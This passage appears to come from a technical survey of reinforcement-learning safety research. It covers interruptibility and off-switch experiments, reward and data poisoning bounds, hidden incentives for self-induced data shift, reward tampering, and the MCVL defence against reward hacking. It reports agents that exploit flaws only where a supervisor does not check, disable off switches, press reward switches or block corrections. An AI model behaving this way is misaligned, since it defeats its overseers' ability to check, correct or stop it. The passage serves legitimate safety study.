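In Langlois and Everitt's main experiment, the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and ends up in the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real attempt, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

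Every algorithm reached the same policy in all of its 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from these policies.

| Algorithm | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

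An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learner is preferable despite its low reward, because its attempts show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed.

But the Q-learner never learns from these aborted attempts. It would exploit the flaw as soon as the supervisor stopped checking, so the checks would have to continue until someone corrected the reward.

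### Tests on small grids

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested interruption with neural networks. An agent crosses a warehouse to a goal, earning 50 for reaching it and losing 1 per step. One tile in a corridor freezes the agent in half the episodes, and it then keeps losing 1 per step until the episode ends at step 100. Stepping on a button prevents this. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns as 42 for the direct route when the agent isn't interrupted and 38 for the route via the button. Counting the frozen episodes, the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, so an agent that maximises reward has a strong reason to press the button.

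Leike and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, did not.

Rainbow's result depended on which action was recorded for training. Leike and colleagues had to change the code so that Rainbow trained on the executed action instead of the proposed one. They also turned off its usual multi-step returns in all their tests, because these would have made it partly on-policy.

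Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch test with tabular agents. Q-learning left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Virtual Sarsa mostly left it alone, but some runs kept alternating between leaving it alone and disabling it, and the average probability of disabling it rose near the end of training. They attribute this to a fixed step size, which does not meet the conditions of the convergence proof.

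### Ignoring damage

An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful changes. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50. The whisky earns an extra 5, but from then on 90% of the agent's moves are random. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because it computes its targets as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues replaced its update with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the flask. With three-step returns, ordinary Rainbow also soon learned to avoid it.

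In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version of the task, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did not. None of the four algorithms did the right thing in both tests, because only the two that drank the whisky refrained from disabling the off switch.

A designer who can tell a supervisor's override from a failure of the agent's own motor can have the agent record the executed action in the first case and the proposed action in the second. The damage to the motor then counts as part of the world, and Q-learning learns to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the change to the action depends on the agent's choice in the current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

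*Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses the same model with causal diagrams, notes that ignoring a possible override is generally suboptimal for the agent. Q-learning is indifferent to overrides because its targets wrongly assume that none will happen. An agent that learned an accurate model of the supervisor and planned with it would take the detour in the route example.

### Larger neural networks

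There is little direct evidence beyond small grids. Rainbow's network in the off-switch test had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the proofs for Q-learning cover only tables. Frequent overrides also make some actions rare in the data, so a network has to guess their values from similar states. It might value "forward" correctly at the entrance because it has seen other corridors, even if the supervisor always stops the robot there. But if the guess is too low, the robot would take the detour, and the supervisor would prevent the moves that could correct the guess. Exploration does not guarantee those moves, because the supervisor can override random actions too.

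In an early test, reported in *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning*, Möhn trained agents with a linear approximator to balance a pole on a cart and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than one unit to the right. The cart's average position shifted left, from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, partly because the results took a long time to stabilise. The interruption also ended the episode instead of replacing the action, so the theorem would not have applied.

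Recent work on overrides mostly studies problems other than whether an agent learns to avoid them. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when a simulated drone regains control after an override. Interruptions disturb the memory in the drone's policy, which raises the risk of a collision afterwards. Their best design reduced these collisions by 74%.

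Conrad and colleagues use a policy-gradient method that leaves the overridden steps out of the actor's update but trains the critic on the whole flight. This would not remove the incentive in the route example, because the supervisor does not override the choice at the fork. The actor's update would still include that choice, and the critic would value the direct route at 22.5. In Conrad and colleagues' training, the interruptions came at random times, so the drone had no route that avoided them.

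Other researchers want the agent to avoid interventions, and treat each one as evidence of a mistake. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions did so by never landing. The paper's method gives a reward of −1 for each intervention but also keeps the policy close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task, and it learned to land.

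*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. This approach does not rely on the learning algorithm being indifferent to interruption. In the route example, it would put the button out of the robot's reach, but a robot that maximises reward could still avoid the supervisor if it found another way to the goal.

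## What happens when the learner's own actions shape its later training data?

A supervisor who overrides actions changes how often a tabular Q-learner sees each action, but usually not what it eventually learns. False rewards do change what it learns, because every update target includes the recorded reward. For example, suppose turning left is worth 5.5 to a delivery robot and turning right is worth 4. If someone adds 2 to every recorded reward for turning right, the robot's estimate for turning right settles at 6, so it turns right.

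Whoever supplies the data can influence what an agent learns. An agent that acts in its environment supplies much of its own data, so it might learn to influence its own training. Whether it does depends on whether anything in training rewards this.

### How quickly a teacher can steer a Q-learner

In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) calculated how many steps a teacher needs to make a tabular Q-learner adopt a chosen policy, whether or not that policy is a good one. The teacher knows the learner's Q-table and algorithm, and influences it mainly through rewards.

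In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $D$ the number of steps to the state hardest to reach. The learner takes a non-greedy action with probability $\varepsilon$, and $p$ is the smallest probability of any possible transition.

| What the teacher controls | Steps needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Rewards, states and actions | $S$ |
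| Rewards and states | $S(A-1)$ |
| Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | Roughly $SAH / (1-\varepsilon)^D$ |
| Rewards only | Roughly $SAH / ((1-\varepsilon)\,p)^D$ |

If the teacher has full control, including over the learner's actions, one step per state is enough, because a large reward gives the target action the highest estimate in that state. If the learner picks its own actions, the teacher may have to lower the estimate of every other action before the learner tries the target one.

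The last two teachers also have to steer the learner to each state, which random exploration slows but does not prevent. If a state is ten steps away and the learner makes a random move one time in ten, it gets there on only 35% of attempts. Each failure can waste a whole episode, which multiplies the number of steps needed by about 2.9. If the right move also works only half the time, the factor is about 2,900.

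These results assume that the teacher can give rewards of any size and that training stops as soon as the learner's greedy actions match the chosen policy. The learner's value estimates may still be badly wrong at that point. If a tabular learner kept exploring with true rewards, the usual convergence result implies that it would eventually unlearn a bad policy.

### When altered rewards cannot steer the learner

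Real rewards have limits, and changing them may be costly. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when an outside party can get a learner to follow a target policy in nearly every episode while changing the rewards only a little in total. They studied problems that are linear in known features.

Steering requires little intervention if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grows with the square root of that number, for example, the total might be 100 after 10,000 episodes and only 1,000 after a million. This is possible when the learner comes to prefer the target policy and the true rewards for that policy need no changes. The outside party then changes rewards only when the learner departs from the policy, which happens rarely.

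They proved an exact condition for this. Some reward function, built from the same features and within the allowed limits, must leave the rewards of the target policy's own actions unchanged while making each of those actions strictly better than every alternative in every state that the policy reaches. If no such function exists, the cost of steering grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

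Suppose a robot can drive at speed 1, 2 or 3, and its estimated reward is always a linear function of speed. The estimate for speed 2 is then the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. An outside party who changes the rewards might make speed 1 or speed 3 look best, but not speed 2. If the estimates were stored in a table with a separate entry for each speed, large enough changes could make speed 2 look best too.

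Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on three simulated control tasks, using linear features learned by a neural network. For each task, they collected 100 learned versions classed as vulnerable under the condition and 100 classed as robust. The learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions, while the attempt to induce it failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The condition predicted the outcome well, but it applies to the learned features and gives no guarantee for the original task.

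### False records in a fixed dataset

An offline learner can't check a suspicious record by trying the action again. Pessimism guards against too little data, but not against false data. Suppose an action's true value is 0.5 and it has 400 records, and the penalty is one over the square root of the number of records, or 0.05. If a faulty sensor adds 3 to a tenth of the rewards, the average rises to 0.8. The pessimistic estimate is then 0.75, well above 0.5, even though it is meant to stay below the true value.

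A larger penalty would cover the error, but only if the designer knew roughly how many records were false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this knowledge is necessary when the data don't cover everything. They also showed that if an adversary can change a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records in a linear problem with $d$ features, any learner's worst-case loss is at least proportional to $d\epsilon$, even if the adversary changes only the rewards.

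Much of that loss may come from features that don't matter. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, studied problems where only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions. Their bound on the loss grows with $\sqrt{s\epsilon}$ rather than the earlier $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, so if 10 of 1,000 features matter, the bound is about a tenth as large. It requires the data to cover only one good policy. They found that subtracting a separate penalty for each state and action can fail here, because a learner that doesn't know which features matter makes the penalties too large, so they used an actor-critic method that avoids such penalties.

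The methods also differ a lot in practice. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, added random noise to 30% of the transitions in several datasets. EDAC and another cautious ensemble method then performed much worse. Implicit Q-learning held up better against errors in states, actions and rewards, but not against errors in next states. Plain imitation's performance fell by only 0.4% on average, but it ignores future rewards and so had less performance to lose.

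Further tests suggested that implicit Q-learning was more robust mainly because it extracts its policy by weighted imitation. A false value changes how strongly the policy copies a recorded action, but cannot push the policy toward actions missing from the data. False next states do more damage because they produce a few extreme targets, which squared error weights heavily. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem with a loss that grows more slowly for large errors, rescaled inputs, and a larger ensemble of critics.

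Deliberate changes to the training data do more damage than random ones. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) compares the two on data for a simulated walking robot. These are the returns in the most damaging setting it reports for each method.

| Method | Clean data | Random noise | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
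| Conservative Q-learning | 3,718 | 3,152 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 411 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,197 |

Implicit Q-learning again lost the least, about a third of its return. But its return on clean data was less than half that of conservative Q-learning, so the comparison may partly reflect poorly chosen settings for implicit Q-learning.

Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that small changes to 1% of a dataset could cut performance by 90%. They connect this to how well the data cover the policy's sequences of actions. If each action is up to 1.5 times as likely under the policy as in the data, a sequence of ten actions can be up to 58 times as likely. Their bound on the value error grows with this ratio, though actual errors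 may be much smaller.

Existing defences against corrupted training data are incomplete. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers computable guarantees on how much limited tampering can change a policy's actions and expected reward, including in tasks with continuous actions. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that even algorithms designed for corrupted data failed under some kinds of corruption. They improved implicit Q-learning, and a version of it designed for corrupted data, by training towards weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

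### Side effects and incentives

An agent that collects its own data always affects what it learns. If the delivery robot underrates the dock, it avoids the dock and so keeps the low estimate. This is a side effect of choosing the action with the highest estimate, not an attempt to protect the low one.

Q-learning maximises return in its environment and has no built-in incentive to choose actions for their effect on its later training. Its target contains the reward and the estimated value of the next state, but nothing about how a transition will change the table of value estimates. Suppose one slow trip today would correct an estimate and improve every trip next month. Q-learning gives the slow trip no credit for that improvement. It also gives no credit to an action that would prevent a mistaken estimate from being corrected.

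The separation is less clear when an action affects later rewards by changing the environment. A news recommender might change its readers' tastes in ways that make their clicks easier to get. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning credits the earlier recommendation with those later clicks, just as it credits turning left with the reward at the dock. A designer who doesn't want this could set the discount factor to 0, so that only the immediate click counts.

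*Exploration Hacking* studies deliberate steering of exploration in language models, but those models are trained by policy gradients, so the paper is not evidence about Q-learning.

### Hidden incentives to change one's own data

Some learners can do better by changing their own future inputs, and setting the discount factor to 0 does not always stop them from doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call the incentive to make such changes hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. A seemingly harmless change to the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive.

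One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The reward depends on both moves.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, the agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

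Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs the agent cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for the two moves stayed close together at about −0.07. Krueger and colleagues found that the failures persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but did not prove that the failures would last forever.

The agent had not learned to plan ahead. It can't see its previous move, so it has only one estimate for each action, and an ε-greedy agent tends to repeat itself. Most of its cooperative moves therefore follow cooperation and earn 0, while during a run of defections, most defections follow another defection and earn −0.5. Cooperation can therefore look as good as defection on average, even though defecting would have earned more at every step. In a table with a separate row for each possible previous move, defection would be 0.5 ahead in both rows.

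The result also required an unusual start. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and set its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the Q-learning agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 is not a complete safeguard when the agent can't see the relevant state, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary Q-learners will fail this way.

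Adding a second layer of selection had a stronger effect. In population-based training, many learners train side by side, and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. Krueger and colleagues used it with a simple policy-gradient learner that also had a discount factor of 0. The learner on its own almost always defected, but large populations with frequent copying often cooperated. Learners that had been cooperating scored well because they benefited from their own earlier moves, so the procedure copied them.

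The same thing happened in a prediction task with two random targets. The best prediction for both was 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target reduced the other's variance at the next step. If that variance would otherwise be 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but lowers the next step's error by 1. Models trained the ordinary way predicted values near 0, while those trained with population-based training often predicted values above 0.5 despite the larger immediate error.

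A developer who trains several Q-learners and keeps the one with the highest reward over a month applies the same kind of selection. This can favour learners that happen to change their future data, even if the individual learners have no incentive to do so.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at each step, so that one learner's investment benefited the next to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in both tests, though with only ten learners and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. Moving the learners also stopped the Q-learning failures.

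The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations have such effects, so it shows how selection can amplify them but doesn't measure their size on a real site.

### Tampering with the reward

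An agent can also affect its data by changing how its environment computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from exploiting a badly written reward that the agent leaves intact. An agent can tamper by changing the reward function, including its code or the human feedback that trains it, or by giving the function false information about the world.

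In one example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area. At each step, it earns 1 for every diamond there and loses 1 for every rock. In a version with a switch, pressing it changes the observed reward for each rock to 10. If an object stays in the goal area for 20 steps, a diamond earns 20, while a rock earns 200 after the agent presses the switch, even though the rock's intended value is −20. A Q-learner trains on the rewards it receives, so once it has tried this often enough, it will press the switch and push rocks into the goal area. It doesn't need a concept of tampering to do this, because pressing the switch is just an action that leads to more reward.

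Under current-reward optimisation, the agent predicts what a plan would lead to, then scores those events with the reward function it has now, even if the plan would replace that function. The plan with the switch and the rock then scores −20, so the agent prefers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues analyse which conditions remove the incentive to tamper, using diagrams of what can influence what. If no path leads from an action through the reward function to the agent's objective, influencing that function can't help the agent, however capable it is.

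This approach can make an agent resist legitimate corrections. Suppose the designer realises that rocks are the useful objects and changes the reward to favour them. If the agent foresees the change and uses the old reward function to score a future spent collecting rocks, that future scores poorly, so the agent has a reason to block the correction. Everitt and colleagues count blocking it as tampering too.

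False information needs a different remedy. An agent that waters tomatoes could put a bucket over its head that makes every tomato look watered. The reward function is unchanged and still gives a high score, so judging the plan by the current function helps only if the agent also predicts the real state of the tomatoes.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Ordinary Q-learning can't apply this idea directly, because it has no reward model for evaluating plans. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies a version of it to the replay buffer. The paper's method, MCVL, checks whether learning from a new transition would lead to a policy that the agent currently rates as worse. If so, MCVL doesn't add the transition to the buffer.

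MCVL adds a reward model, a network trained to predict the observed reward for each state and action. When the agent receives a reward close to the prediction, the algorithm adds the transition to the buffer without further checks. Otherwise, it makes two forecasts by training two copies of the agent for the same number of updates, one on the existing buffer and one on the buffer plus the new transition.

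It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states for $n$ steps and scores each run by

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the reward model and $Q$ is the agent's critic. Both stay fixed while the algorithm scores the two policies. If $\hat{J}$ is a policy's average score, the algorithm accepts the transition only when

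$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{with}}) \ge \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{without}})$$

Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

Suppose an agent that has learned to value diamonds presses the switch, pushes a rock into the goal area and receives a reward of 10, when its reward model predicted −1. The copy that trains on this transition learns to push rocks. The reward model still rates rocks at −1, so this copy scores lower than the copy trained without the transition, and the algorithm discards the transition. The algorithm would keep a transition with a surprising reward for a better route to the diamonds, because the resulting policy would score higher.

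### The 2-epsilon guarantee

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true return under the reward that the designer intended. Suppose the score is never off by more than $\epsilon$ for either policy. If learning from the transition would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, then

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{\text{with}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{with}}) + \epsilon < J(\pi_{\text{without}}) - \epsilon \le \hat{J}(\pi_{\text{without}})$$

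and MCVL rejects it. For example, with $\epsilon = 3$ and true returns of 40 with the transition and 50 without it, the scores can be at most 43 and at least 47. If the true returns were 46 and 50, the scores could be 49 and 47, and a harmful transition would get through. By the same argument, MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.

The size of $\epsilon$ depends on the two learned functions. If the reward model is off by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the critic by at most $\epsilon_Q$, and the forecasts run in the true environment, then

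$$\epsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

apart from sampling error. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon_R = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_Q = 20$, runs of 10 steps give a limit of about 19, and runs of 100 steps give about 14. Longer runs help here because they rely less on the critic. The actual errors in the comparison may be smaller, since both policies face the same judge and many errors cancel.

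The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it does not limit how far performance could fall if the algorithm admitted many transitions that each caused a loss smaller than $2\epsilon$.

### Seven tasks with a flawed reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL with Double DQN on four gridworlds and with TD3 on three simulated robots, using ten random seeds for each task.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the observed reward |
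|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell at the bottom pays an extra 5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cost of crossing depends on whether a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water dry tomatoes | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds and avoid rocks | A switch makes rocks pay 10 |
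| Reacher | Move an arm to a target | Staying in a small region pays 50 once |
| Ant | Walk forward | A sensor fault pays a bonus for hard contact at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A sensor fault pays a bonus for running with the front low |

The ordinary agents learned to exploit the flaws. In all seven tasks, MCVL's final true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the intended reward. On the three robots, it did much better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training, so it had not avoided the flaws merely by not learning further. In a version of Box Moving where the extra reward did not conflict with the task, MCVL accepted every transition.

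The forecasts have to be long enough. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent reward hacking. The policy changed only after the critic had begun to assign value to the new behaviour, and by then the judge rated it favourably. Discarding every transition with a surprising reward also did worse, because some of those transitions contained useful information.

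They also examined keeping the policy close to a known safe one. This works only if, at some penalty strength, the intended policy scores higher than both the safe policy and the one that exploits the flaw. In Rocks and Diamonds, no such strength existed for any of the ten seeds. In Absent Supervisor, one existed for 40% to 100% of the seeds, depending on how they measured closeness and turned value estimates into policies.

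But the full check was often unnecessary. An agent trained with a fixed reward model from the start, without any forecasts, matched one trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the reward model contained errors. It hacked the reward in Absent Supervisor, and in one Ant run its predicted return rose far above any achievable return while its true performance collapsed. The agent had exploited an error in its learned values, as in the earlier failures with unfamiliar actions.

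### What the check depends on

MCVL needs initial data that contain no reward hacking. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected these data in safe versions without the flaw. For the robots, random actions were enough because they rarely triggered the faulty bonuses. In Box Moving, MCVL avoided hacking with every random seed after 300 steps of initial training, but without initial training it did no better than the ordinary agent. A designer who doesn't know where the flaw is may find it hard to build a safe version or to confirm that old data are free of reward hacking.

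The forecasts also take extra computation, and training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks even though the algorithm checked only surprising rewards. Most of the tests ran the forecast policies in the true simulator, but no simulator matches a real robot exactly. A learned model of the environment worked in Box Moving, the only task where Opryshko and colleagues tested one.

MCVL needed more help in Tomato Watering, where it avoided the bucket only when the designer supplied a forecasting model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes, which the bucket hides. A forecast based on what the agent sees would show a garden full of watered tomatoes and would receive a high score.

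MCVL uses a learned value estimate to decide which transitions to accept for training, and that estimate can share the errors it is meant to catch. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent circled to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. If the reward model had learned that boosts are valuable, MCVL would accept transitions that lead to more circling. Many of these transitions would not trigger a check, because their rewards would match the reward model's predictions.

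MCVL can also preserve bad initial values. If the initial data taught the agent to prefer rocks and the designer later corrected the reward, the new rewards would differ from the agent's predictions, and a policy trained on them would score badly under the agent's old values. MCVL could then discard the transitions that would correct the mistake.
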